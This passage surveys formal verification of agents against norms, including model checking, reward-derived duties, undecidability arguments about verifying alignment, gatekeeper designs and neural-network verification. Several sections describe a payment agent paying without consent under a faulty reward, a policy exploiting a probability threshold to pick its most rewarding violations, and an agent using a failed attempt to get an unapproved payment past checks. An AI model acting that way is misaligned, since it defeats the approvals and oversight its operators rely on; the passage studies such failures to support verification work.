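Norm Compliance CTL treats all violations as equally serious. Gasparini and colleagues instead use their severity ranking to set limits for a model checker. In their sea-patrol example, each world gets a level from 1 (fully compliant) to 15. If the drone intercepts an intruder, it abandons its monitoring and reveals its location, so that world is at level 3. If the drone keeps monitoring and somebody reports the intruder but nobody intercepts it, the level is 6. Counting violations alone would reverse the order, because the first world has two violations and the second has only one.

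The model checker PRISM can then check properties that cover a range of levels, such as whether the patrol can complete a plan without leaving levels 1 to 5, where it intercepts every intruder. Gasparini and colleagues acknowledge that their method assigns severity to single norms, so it can't express that two moderate violations are much worse together. A payment agent that skips a log entry and pays without consent might be such a case, since the missing entry hides the payment.

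Both methods assume something about which agents comply or how badly they violate the norms. A designer who knows nothing about the agents that will join the system has little basis for either assumption. Knobbout, Dastani and Meyer (2016), in *Formal Frameworks for Verifying Normative Multi-agent Systems*, address this situation in two ways. The first is a logic with "compliance types" for the agents. The second uses mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules so that self-interested participants produce a desired outcome. The second approach replaces the assumption that agents obey with an assumption about what they want, which may be just as hard to establish for an agent built by a stranger.

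### Preventing a violation and punishing it

Deleting a transition from a model shows what would happen if an agent complied with a norm. A designer can also build the system so that the agent cannot violate the norm. *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, by Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, calls this regimentation and contrasts it with enforcement, in which the system lets a violation happen and then responds to it.

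Their programming language supports both. In their example, a railway passenger can walk onto the platform without a ticket, and the system then imposes a €10 fine. Boarding the train without a ticket is impossible. The program labels both situations as violations, but gives the second a special label, and the language blocks any action that would lead to a state with that label. With [a] φ for "φ holds after every way of doing a", the two norms become:

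- **Punishment:** *no ticket → [enter] (violation ∧ fined)*
- **Prevention:** *no ticket → [enter, then board] false*

Since "false" never holds, the second formula can be true only if there is no way of doing both actions without a ticket. (Both formulas also assume that the passenger starts outside the platform and the train.)

A proof of the first formula guarantees only the fine and doesn't prevent or undo the violation. That may be enough for an unpaid train fare, but a fine after an unapproved payment doesn't bring the money back, and it deters only an agent designed to take fines into account. Punishment also requires the system to observe the violation, as Dastani and colleagues stress. If a forged "yes" looks like a genuine one, no rule that depends on detecting the forgery will apply. Prevention is better for large transfers, but it also stops the agent from breaking a rule for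 a good reason, such as an emergency bill.

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that the response to disobedience should depend on its type. Their architecture separates monitoring what agents do, classifying any disobedience, and choosing a response. It punishes trolls and ignores them when considering rule changes, but for another type of disobedience it applies a sanction and logs the case as a sign that the rule may need changing. If the payment agent repeatedly breaks the approval rule because the approver is away, the company should probably appoint a deputy.

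### Programs with beliefs, goals and plans

All the checks so far treat an agent as a set of possible moves. Some agent programming languages make more of the agent visible, because their programs store explicit beliefs and goals, along with rules for acting on them, such as "if you want to have eaten, and believe that both chopsticks are on the table, pick up the right one".

The MCAPL framework checks programs of this kind by running them on a shared layer of Java code inside Java Pathfinder, a model checker that can return to earlier points in a Java program's execution and try the alternatives. Because it checks the program itself, nobody has to write a separate description of the program, which removes one opportunity for error. Formulas can contain B(agent, φ), which is true when φ follows from the agent's stored beliefs. Unlike K, B can be true when φ is false.

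In *Model Checking Normative Agent Organisations*, Dennis, Tinnemeier and Meyer added a language for norms and sanctions to the framework and tested it on the dining philosophers problem. Three agents sit round a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two chopsticks to eat. If each agent picks up the chopstick on its right and waits for the other one, nobody ever eats. The norms therefore require some agents to start with the right chopstick and others with the left. An agent that breaks the norms loses its food, and an agent that puts both chopsticks down after eating gets more.

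Three properties were checked with three groups of agents. The agents in the first group follow the norms. Those in the second all have the same program and start on the right. Those in the third act almost at random, with at most five actions each.

| Property | Norm-following agents | Identical agents | Random agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| If all hold their right chopstick, or all their left, at least one believes it has eaten | True (40 min) | False (2 min) | False (16 s) |
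| No agent that has been punished has food | True (40 min) | True (30 min) | False (11 s) |
| After breaking the norms, an agent either stays without food or later earns a reward | True (67 min) | True (62 min) | True (15 h) |

The last check took 15 hours because random agents reach many more states, 256,049 compared with about 10,000 for the other groups. The run times are long for so few states because each step executes a lot of Java code and Java Pathfinder is slow.

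Checking the norm-following agents also exposed a bug in the program that enforces the norms. When an agent reached for a chopstick that a neighbour was holding, the program sent no reply. The agent could then assume that it had the chopstick and reach for its other one, which broke the norms even though the agent was trying to comply. Dennis and colleagues note that the bug would have been hard to find without access to the agents' internal states, because the property that revealed it doesn't hold for agents in general. A failed check with random agents would therefore not have suggested a bug.

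### Choosing the option believed to be least bad

Access to an agent's beliefs also allows a verifier to check how the agent chooses when every option breaks some rule. Suppose the approver is away and an invoice is about to become overdue. The payment agent can pay without consent, pay late, or send the approver another request. Its program ranks these options by how bad it believes them to be and picks the least bad one. The theorem to prove is then

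*always (agent does a → there is no available option b with B(agent, a is worse than b))*

In words, the agent never chooses an option it believes is worse than another available option. A verifier can let the incoming messages take every possible value, so the proof covers every set of beliefs the agent might form. The proof rules out real faults, such as a rule that makes the agent pay before it has compared the options.

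But the proof is relative to those beliefs. If a forged "yes" arrives, the agent believes it has consent and that paying is the best option. It pays the fraudster, and the theorem still holds. To conclude that the agent never pays without consent, a verifier also needs the premise that whenever the agent believes payment is approved, it is, *always (B(agent, approved) → approved)*. This premise is false if someone can forge messages on the channel.

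The ranking is one of the agent's beliefs too. If a programmer ranks late payment as worse than payment without consent, the proof succeeds for an agent that routinely pays without consent. The theorem also covers only the options the agent considers, so an agent whose program has no plan for calling the approver's deputy can satisfy it while missing the best option. The method doesn't apply directly to language models, which have no list of stored beliefs for a checker to read.

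### Duties derived from rewards

Many agents have no explicit beliefs or rules. They learn to maximise a reward, a number their designers give them to measure how well they are doing. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for entering each state. A policy selects an action in every state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1 for each step.

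*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) explains *expected act utilitarianism*, a logic of duties for such agents. It is one of the stit logics, named for "sees to it that". A stit model is a tree of moments that branches into the future, and a history is one complete path through the tree. Each history has a value, and an action at a moment limits which histories can still happen.

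Unfolding every possible sequence of events from the initial state translates a Markov decision process into such a tree. Each visit to a state becomes a new moment, and the actions available in the state become the choices at that moment. The translation carries over the probabilities and rewards so that an action is optimal in the tree exactly when it is optimal in the original process. An agent ought to see to it that φ if φ holds when the agent acts optimally. So the agent's duties are whatever is true of the best policy, and a probabilistic model checker can compute them.

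A wrong reward therefore yields wrong duties. Suppose the payment agent gets 10 points for paying an invoice, with γ = 0.9 per day, and the approver is certain to consent after a known number of days:

| Reward for paying | Days until consent | Value of paying now | Value of waiting | What the agent "ought" to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 8.1 | Pay without consent |
| 10, or 5 without consent | 2 | 5 | 8.1 | Wait |
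| 10, or 5 without consent | 10 | 5 | 3.5 | Pay without consent |

In the first row, the company forgot to penalise unapproved payments, so the logic makes it the agent's duty to pay without approval. An agent that does so meets all its obligations in this sense and will pass a check of whether it does its duty. The penalty in the second row fixes this unless the approver is away for a long time.

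The translation can still help an auditor. If the company computes the agent's duties and finds that getting consent isn't among them, it learns before deployment that the reward is wrong. But it can learn this only by comparing those duties with a norm it wrote down separately.

### Keeping the norm separate from the reward

Makarova and Abbas therefore use the reward to describe the agent's mission and a separate formula to state the norm. Their example is a home-care robot that should remind an elderly person to take medication, help with the shower and make breakfast, all as quickly as possible. By custom, breakfast follows the shower on most days, medication follows breakfast except on fasting days, and the person may linger over coffee. Expressing all of this in one reward would be very error-prone.

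A typical norm in their system has the form P≥λ(φ until ψ), which means that with probability at least λ, φ holds until ψ does. For the payment agent, the norm could be that no payment happens until the approver has consented. If λ is 1, the agent can't pay without consent in any row of the table above, however high the reward for doing so.

This solves only part of the problem, because the agent still follows a faulty reward in everything the formula doesn't mention, and the probabilities in the model have to be right. A threshold below 1 also permits some violations, and the agent can choose the ones that earn it the most reward. Suppose λ is 0.95 and one invoice in twenty goes to an approver who takes ten days. A policy that pays only these invoices without consent meets the threshold and earns more reward than one that always waits.

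Makarova and Abbas discuss the objection that a norm is just a second, hidden reward, since duties in this logic come from maximising value. They suspect that for some norms, no reward attached to single states would produce the right behaviour. Values would then have to belong to whole histories, and one would need a logical formula to determine which value each history gets. Since that formula would already specify the right behaviour, the hidden reward would be unnecessary.

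Their algorithm looks for a policy with a high reward among those that satisfy the norm:

1. Find any policy that satisfies the norm from the initial state.
2. For each state, compute the probability that the agent satisfies the norm from there under the current policy.
3. For each action available in that state, compute the same probability on the assumption that the agent takes this action and then goes back to the current policy. Discard the actions for which it is below λ.
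4. Among the remaining actions, find the one with the highest expected reward, and switch to it if it improves the policy.
5. Repeat until no state changes.

Makarova and Abbas state a theorem that this process ends with a policy that satisfies the norm and is locally optimal, meaning no permitted change of action in a single state would increase the reward. The process must end because there are finitely many policies and every switch is an improvement.

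Their proof that the policy still satisfies the norm after each switch has a gap, because step 3 applies the threshold in each state separately, while the norm is about the initial state. Suppose λ is ½, and the first move leads to failure half the time and otherwise to a state with two routes. The current policy takes a route that always succeeds, so its overall probability of success is ½. The other route has a higher reward but succeeds only half the time. That meets the threshold in its own state, so the algorithm switches to it, and the overall probability falls to ¼. Anyone who uses the algorithm should therefore check the final policy from the initial state, as Makarova and Abbas did in their experiments.

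Those experiments used two small models. In a four-state model, the agent had to reach a certain state with probability at least 0.4, and the algorithm found the best policy, with a value of 71.05. In a six-state model of a robot on a grid, the algorithm got stuck at a policy with a value of 26.03, although the best policy that satisfies the norm has a value of 78.71. A locally optimal policy can therefore satisfy the norm but do the job poorly.

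Letting the algorithm sometimes pick a permitted action at random helps it escape, but the theorem doesn't cover this version. In a harder task, the robot had to reach a goal while avoiding a hazard with probability at least 0.85. With the best setting, the algorithm chose at random 40% of the time and found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs.

Such a formula also can't easily express exceptions, such as the fasting days. Neufeld's dissertation describes the Normative Supervisor, a module that translates the agent's situation and a set of norms into a deontic logic whose rules can have exceptions. A theorem prover then recommends actions to the learning agent and evaluates the actions the agent takes. The aim is for the agent to comply "as much as possible", even when it can't comply fully.

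## How much can be computed

The eight-state model of the payment agent covers a single invoice. Suppose each further invoice adds its own four yes/no variables and moves through the same eight states independently of the others. Two invoices give 64 reachable states, and ten give 8¹⁰, or about a billion, although each invoice adds only a few lines to the model's description. In general, n yes/no variables have 2ⁿ combinations, so each extra variable can double the number of states, a problem known as state explosion.

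Many published results understate how long model checking takes in practice because they measure running time against the number of states and transitions, as if these were already listed. A user of MCMAS instead writes a short program, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the program's length, a problem known as state explosion. An algorithm that takes time proportional to the number of states can therefore take time exponential in the length of the program. For agents that can see the whole state, for example, checking whether a group can reach a goal takes polynomial time on a listed model but exponential time on a model written in a compact programming language.

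### What it costs to check strategic ability

In October 2026, He and colleagues worked out these costs for agents that see only part of the state and choose each action from what they see at that moment. Their results use the following complexity classes:

- P: a computer can solve the problem in polynomial time, meaning that the time is at most some fixed power of the input's length.
- NP: a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take much longer.
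- Δ2P: polynomial time is enough if the computer gets instant answers to NP questions along the way.
- PSPACE: a polynomial amount of memory is enough, however long the computation takes.
- P^NEXP: polynomial time is enough given instant answers to a harder kind of question, where a proposed solution can be exponentially long and checking it can take exponential time.
- AEXP(poly): the problem amounts to finding out who wins a two-player game with polynomially many turns, where each move can be exponentially long and working out the winner at the end can take exponential time.

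| Question | Model with all states listed | Model described by variables |
|---|---|---|
| Can a group bring something about in one step from the actual state? | P | PSPACE |
| Can it do so with one strategy that works in every state its members consider possible? | Between NP and Δ2P | P^NEXP |
| Can a group reach a goal over time? | Δ2P | P^NEXP |
| Does a formula of epistemic strategy logic hold? | PSPACE | AEXP(poly) |

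The computation required jumps because strategies get so long. An operator with 30 indicator lights can face about a billion screens, and a strategy has to specify a command for each. Epistemic strategy logic requires even more computation because its formulas can alternate between "some strategy" and "every strategy", as in "the operator has a strategy such that, whatever strategy the agent adopts, the approver has a strategy...".

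The one-step results matter for the off switch. From the actual state, only the operator's current command affects the result, so the checker doesn't have to search through whole strategies. But a useful shutdown requirement needs one strategy that works in every state the operator considers possible, which raises the complexity to P^NEXP even for formulas about single steps.

These are worst-case results, and MCMAS still handled 60 dining cryptographers in seconds. But no future algorithm will be fast on every model, even if P equals NP, because P^NEXP and AEXP(poly) contain all exponential-time problems, some of which provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that a machine-checked proof in October 2026 refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. These completeness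 results still stand, because He and colleagues prove them by polynomial-time reductions without assuming the hypothesis.

### Operators who remember

So far the operator's next command has depended only on the current screen, but real operators remember what they have already tried. If agents can use everything they have observed, no algorithm can decide in general whether a group of them has a winning strategy. Researchers cited this result for years based on unpublished work, until Dima and Ţiplea (2011) proved it in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*.

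The proof turns any Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited memory tape, into a game with three players. Players 1 and 2 cooperate, and each can observe only one fact about the state. Player 3 chooses which of many branches the game follows, each representing a cell of the tape or a border between cells. Neighbouring branches look identical to player 1 or player 2, so that player must act the same way in both. This forces neighbouring cells to change consistently. Any wrong action leads to an error state. Players 1 and 2 can avoid errors forever only by acting out the machine's computation, and only if the machine never stops. An algorithm that could determine whether they can avoid errors forever would therefore solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given machine ever stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can solve this problem for all machines.

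In *Decidability results for ATL∗ with imperfect information and perfect recall*, Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) show that the problem becomes decidable again when observations are hierarchical, meaning that the players can be ranked so that each sees everything lower-ranked players see. If a clerk and a supervisor can stop the payment agent only by acting together, the company can meet this condition by showing the supervisor everything on the clerk's screen.

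### Shortcuts and what they give up

Abstraction merges states that differ only in details that seem irrelevant. For example, a verifier might replace the exact amount of each invoice with "small" or "large". If the simplified model keeps every run of the original, then an "always" rule that holds in the simplified model also holds in the original. But a violation found in the simplified model may not occur in the original, because the simplification can add runs.

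A verifier can also exploit symmetry. If ten invoices all follow the same rules, the verifier only has to track how many are in each of the eight states, not which ones. That reduces about a billion combined states to 19,448. But the invoices have to be interchangeable, so a special rule for one supplier undoes part of the reduction.

Bounded search examines only runs up to a set length. In the model with a forging channel, a one-step search finds no violation because the unapproved payment takes two steps to reach (1 → 5 → 7). Finding no violation within the limit rules out violations in longer runs only if the verifier also shows that every reachable state can be reached within that limit. For this model, that requires a limit of three steps.

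Restricting agents to memoryless strategies makes strategic ability decidable, but it can produce wrong answers. Suppose the payment agent runs on one of two servers, a command to the wrong server has no effect, and the operator's screen never changes. A memoryless operator sends the same command forever, so the checker reports that the operator can't guarantee stopping the agent. A real operator would try one server and then the other. This error is safe because it understates the operator's control. But the same restriction is dangerous when a verifier wants to show that the *agent* has no strategy for getting an unapproved payment through, because a language model has the earlier conversation in its input and can use what a failed attempt revealed.

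### Rice's theorem

Some authors argue that verifying alignment is impossible, however much computing power is available. Most of their arguments start from Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what programs do rather than how their text is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

No checker can decide, for every program, whether that program ever pays without approval. For any program M, we can write a payment agent that simulates M and, if M stops, pays an invoice without approval. This agent pays without approval exactly when M stops, so a checker that worked for every program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

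This rules out a single procedure that is right about every program, but it is still possible to prove things about a particular program. If an agent's code has only one payment instruction, and that instruction runs only after a check for approval, a verifier can prove that the agent never pays without approval, even with infinitely many possible inputs. A verifier can also return "don't know" and reject every program it can't prove safe, though it will then reject some harmless ones, such as the agent above when M never stops. The theorem doesn't apply to finite models, because a checker can examine all their states.

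In 2021 Alfonseca and co-authors used Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is contained. Fox (2024) disputes this in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, finding that the theorem does not in general settle whether traits such as being contained or moral are decidable.

### Impossibility arguments and their definitions

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) treats an AI system as a program. The system is aligned if a judge function, which takes an input and an output and returns "true" or "false", returns "true" for every input and the system's output on it. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary system is aligned. Melo and colleagues stress that this result is about arbitrary systems, and conclude that engineers should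 build systems from parts with proven properties and make sure that they always halt. An ordinary neural network with L bits of input always halts, so one could in principle check all 2ᴸ inputs. For an invoice of 2,000 characters, that would be about 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ inputs.

Guaranteed halting does not by itself make it decidable whether an agent ever breaks a rule. Consider a payment agent that, on receiving invoice number n, runs some program M for n steps and pays without approval if M has stopped by then. The agent finishes every invoice, but whether it ever breaks the rule depends on whether M ever stops. The question becomes decidable if the agent also has a step limit that is the same for all inputs, since it can then read only a limited amount of text. Melo and colleagues propose a step counter for agents that run in a loop, and they acknowledge that a system that always halts can still be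 misaligned. Their argument takes the judge function as given, although nobody can write one for much of what people want from an aligned agent.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is *trusted* if some people assume it is accurate. It is *human-level* if it has at least some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

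Panigrahy and Sharan's proof uses a program that queries the system about whether the program itself always stops. If the system answers yes, the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops at once. An accurate system can't answer yes, so the program stops. Anyone who assumes that the system is accurate can therefore prove that the program stops, but the system can never give that answer. They extend the result to whether a program enters harmful states, and also prove a version for finite problems. For any time limit T, people can give a short proof that a certain program does not stop within T steps, but the system can only answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps itself.

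The conclusion depends heavily on the definition of "human-level", because one contrived failure is enough to disqualify a system. A system that correctly verified every program anyone wanted to use, but abstained on this one, would not count as human-level. The human proof also assumes that the system is accurate, so someone who doubts its accuracy has no proof. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result concerns the worst case, but suggest that general-purpose systems might plausibly make such self-referential calls. A company whose verifier answers "don't know" about a payment agent can decline to use that agent.

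*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the broader claim that verifiably safe general AI is structurally impossible. It defines AGI as a system that can run any program (Turing-complete) and can modify itself without restriction. No universal verifier can decide whether arbitrary programs are safe while always being right, always giving an answer and always being fast. The paper also uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether a safety property will survive the program's next self-modification.

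Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier can check any single fixed, finite system, but infers that certification can last only once a system stops changing what it computes. This doesn't follow, because the theorem is about procedures that must work for all programs, not about how one program changes over time. Suppose the payment agent rewrites its invoice-reading code every night but can't alter the separate code that checks for approval before each payment. One proof of the approval rule then covers every version, even if the agent's behaviour never stops changing. The paper treats restrictions on self-modification as a loss of generality, but here the agent loses only the ability to remove a check that the company wants to keep.

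The paper also claims that any verifier can inspect only part of a system's behaviour, so a system could behave well in that part and badly everywhere else. This is true of testing, but a proof that starts from the program's code can cover all inputs.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. It assumes that general AI needs this expressiveness. Even if it does, a system that is unpredictable in general can still be predictable in a particular respect. For example, nobody can predict everything that a program will do if it can run any other program, but it can't send money without access to the bank.

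### Designing systems for verification

A company could give its bank credentials to a small gatekeeper program and let the language model run without restrictions on a computer that doesn't have them. The gatekeeper sends a transfer only if it holds a valid approval for the invoice being paid. A verifier then has to prove that the gatekeeper follows this rule and that no other route to the money exists. This doesn't require predicting what the language model will do, and the gatekeeper can have few enough states for a model checker to examine them all.

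For more complicated rules, the company could require the agent to attach a proof to each proposed action, an approach called proof-carrying code. Finding a proof may take a lot of intelligence, but a small fixed program can check it. The checker doesn't have to be an AGI, which answers Gumbau Mezquita's objection that an AGI supervising another AGI would need a supervisor of its own. But as Gumbau Mezquita points out, the agent can't take a safe action if its proof is too complex for the checker, so an urgent payment might have to wait for a human.

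Both designs need an exact rule and a point where a small program can stop a violation. Payments meet these requirements, but honest advice doesn't meet either one.

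## Verifying agents that are neural networks

No gatekeeper program can recognise subtly bad advice, so a proof that rules out such advice would have to be about the language model itself. This is possible in principle because a trained network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, but the main obstacle is the network's size.

### From a network to a set of constraints

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and applies a simple function to the sum. In many of the networks that verifiers handle best, this function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A ReLU unit is linear on each side of zero, so a network of such units is piecewise linear.

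*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states the verification problem in its usual form. Someone specifies a continuous set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and the verifier has to show that no input in the first set produces an output in the second. Testing can't cover infinitely many inputs, so the verifier splits the problem into cases. Each case assumes, for every unit, whether its sum is positive or negative, which makes the output a linear function of the input and easy to check. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, and the problem is NP-hard.

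Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, give an example with two ReLU units that shows how verifiers avoid most of this work, and why they can't avoid all of it. The inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and the units compute

y₁ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and y₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂).

Suppose a payment agent pays only if the score s = y₁ − y₂ is above 0. It never pays, and we want to prove this.

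**Intervals.** Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, computes a lower and an upper bound for each unit. Since x₂ − x₁ lies between −1 and 1, y₁ lies between 0 and 1. Similarly, y₂ lies between 0 and 2. So s lies between −2 and 1, which doesn't rule out a payment. But s could equal 1 only if y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0, and y₁ is 1 only when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, which makes y₂ equal 1 as well. The intervals are too loose because they ignore that both units share the same inputs.

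**Linear bounds.** A tighter method bounds each unit by linear functions of the inputs. For any v between −1 and 1, max(0, v) is at most (v + 1)/2. The sum in y₂ is never negative, so y₂ is simply x₁ + x₂. This gives

s ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 − (x₁ + x₂) = 0.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ ≤ 0.5,

which is better but still not enough.

Only y₁ needs splitting into two cases. If x₂ ≥ x₁, then s = (x₂ − x₁) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₁. If x₂ < x₁, then y₁ = 0 and s = −(x₁ + x₂). In both cases s cannot be above 0, so the agent never pays.

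Mixed-integer linear programming leaves the splitting to a general-purpose solver. A variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, selects the case for y₁:

y₁ ≥ 0, y₁ ≥ x₂ − x₁, y₁ ≤ δ, y₁ ≤ x₂ − x₁ + 1 − δ.

With δ = 1 these constraints force y₁ = x₂ − x₁, and with δ = 0 they force y₁ = 0. The solver then looks for the highest possible s, which is 0.

Bound propagation is sound but incomplete. If its bounds exclude every unsafe output, the property holds, but if they don't, the property may still hold. Solvers give exact answers but are too slow for large networks. The best current tools therefore combine the two, computing linear bounds on a graphics processor and splitting the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

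### Networks that act over time

An agent's actions change what it observes next, so a verifier also has to model the environment. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2020) does this for systems of several agents that combine neural networks with control logic. It translates the whole system into a mixed-integer program. The agents have no memory, and the formulas cover only a limited number of steps.

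A payment agent needs memory because approval may arrive days before the invoice is due. Hosseini and colleagues verify agents with recurrent networks, whose memory is a list of numbers carried from each step to the next. At each step, every agent observes part of the environment, updates its memory and acts. The environment then moves to one of several possible states, and a proof covers all of them.

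The method assumes that a finite combination of linear inequalities can describe the networks, the environment and the starting states. Hosseini and colleagues call this assumption insignificant, because ReLU networks satisfy it and piecewise-linear functions can approximate other systems as closely as desired. But a proof about an approximated system applies to the original only if the verifier also accounts for the approximation error. This condition applies to their test environments, including a pendulum, where they replaced trigonometric functions with piecewise-linear approximations.

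For formulas about a fixed number of steps, the problem is decidable. Each step adds a fixed number of variables and constraints, so the whole run becomes one finite mixed-integer program. For formulas with an unlimited "always" or "eventually", Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm works in every case. They use three partial methods instead:

- To prove "eventually φ" or refute "always φ", the verifier checks every run up to a set length.
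- To refute "eventually φ", it looks for a run that returns to an earlier state without reaching φ. The system could then repeat this loop forever.
- To prove "always φ", it looks for an invariant, which is a set of states that contains all the starting states and that the system can never leave. If φ holds throughout the set, it always holds.

Any of these searches may end without an answer. Hosseini and colleagues set a time limit of 10,000 seconds per check and tested four simulated environments:

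| Environment | Recurrent layers in each network | Property | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole: balance a pole on a moving cart | One of 16 or 32 units, or two of 16 | The pole always stays nearly upright and the cart near the centre | 2 to 12 s with layers of 16; with 32 units, 41 s or more, and two of four checks timed out |
| Pendulum: swing a pendulum up | One of 10 or 20 units, or two of 10 | The pendulum eventually gets close to upright | Up to 8,626 s; three of twelve checks timed out |
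| Lunar Lander: land a craft in wind | Two of 32 units | The craft's tilt is below a limit after a given number of steps | 396 to 553 s for ten steps |
| Simple Spread: two or four agents cover landmarks | Two of 8 units | Within a time limit, the first agent reaches a landmark and stays, or keeps returning to one | Almost exponential growth with the number of steps, up to nine |

The Cart Pole network with two layers of 16 units provably keeps the pole balanced forever, while the one with a single layer of 16 fails every version of the test. On Lunar Lander, bound propagation alone proved the property for the first two steps in about a tenth of a second, but its bounds were too loose for most later steps. An earlier method by Hosseini and Lomuscio took 1,392 to 2,241 seconds for ten steps, so combining bounds with a solver helps a lot. These networks are tiny, though, and ten steps is only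 a short stretch of an agent's operation.

The basic statements in this work's formulas are linear inequalities about the environment, such as "the tilt is below 0.1". A modeller could include *paid* and *approved* as environment variables with values 0 and 1 and check *always (paid → approved)*. But the logic has no operator for duties or knowledge, so it can't express that the agent *knows* it has approval. Checking that would require comparing all reachable states in which the network's memory is the same, and this memory is a list of real numbers with infinitely many possible values.

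### How large a network can be

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares verifiers on single networks without an environment loop. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools on 24 main sets of tasks. The previous year's competition had 8 teams and 16 main sets, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 tasks included:

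| Network | Parameters | What the verifier has to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers with safety certificates, for simple control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | The system stays safe from every certified state in a bounded space |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the same class |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten properties of the turns that the network advises |
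| Vision transformers with two or three layers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The class stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than 1/255 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The class stays the same when somebody alters between one and all of the pixels |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main tasks, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. The competing teams voted on which sets of tasks to include in the main track, so α,β-CROWN's 94% success rate doesn't show that it can answer 94% of questions about real networks.

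Networks are also easier to verify if developers train them for it, but this can make them less accurate. One such image classifier in the competition labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly. For 66.0% of the test images, a verifier could also prove that changing each pixel value by up to 2/255 would not alter the correct label.

Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Their longer-term goal is to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

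### Why robustness is not a norm

Most of these tasks concern local robustness, which means that a network gives the same answer for every input close to a chosen one. The answer does not have to be right, so a payment agent that always pays is perfectly robust. Local robustness also covers only inputs close to the chosen ones.

In some places, the approval rule even requires the opposite of robustness. Emails that read "I do approve" and "I do not approve" differ by one word, but the agent must behave differently in response to each.

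The sentence classifier in the competition shows how hard it is to apply these methods to text. Its developers wanted to verify, among other things, that a chatbot recognises when a user asks whether it is human. They generated paraphrases of each question, and a separate language model turned each paraphrase into 30 numbers. The verifier checked every point in the smallest box containing the paraphrases. A proof therefore covers the small classifier but not the language model that produced the numbers, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

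*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas et al., 2025) comes closer to verifying a norm. It checks the rule that a car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front. One network detects lights and cars in a dashcam image, another chooses whether to brake, and the verifier bounds the probability that the two outputs satisfy the rule. The bound covers only small changes to particular images. The rule also refers to what the first network detects, so if that network misses a red light in the original image and in all the altered ones, the car can drive through it while the rule counts as satisfied.

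If a network is small enough, as the controllers in the competition are, a verifier can check it over a whole bounded state space, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's choice of examples. Nobody has done anything comparable for a language model, and it is hard to see how to define the set of all emails in which the approver has not consented.

### Language models: proofs and statistics

For large language models, *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) finds that existing guarantees cover software wrapped around the network, random samples of prompts, or recorded traces, but not the network's worst-case behaviour. The largest worst-case result so far appears to be for GPT-2-small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) verifies that model's output end to end, but the property it verifies is again stability within a very small distance of a given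 input.

Researchers can prove a different kind of statement about much larger networks. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so each complete response has an exact probability. BEAVER, a tool that Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, describe, uses this to bound the probability that the response to one prompt meets a requirement:

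1. Take the most probable response, or beginning of a response, that BEAVER hasn't dealt with yet.
2. If it is unfinished, run the network once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens.
3. If it is complete, use a checking program to decide whether it meets the requirement.
4. Repeat until every remaining possibility is very improbable or the computing budget runs out.

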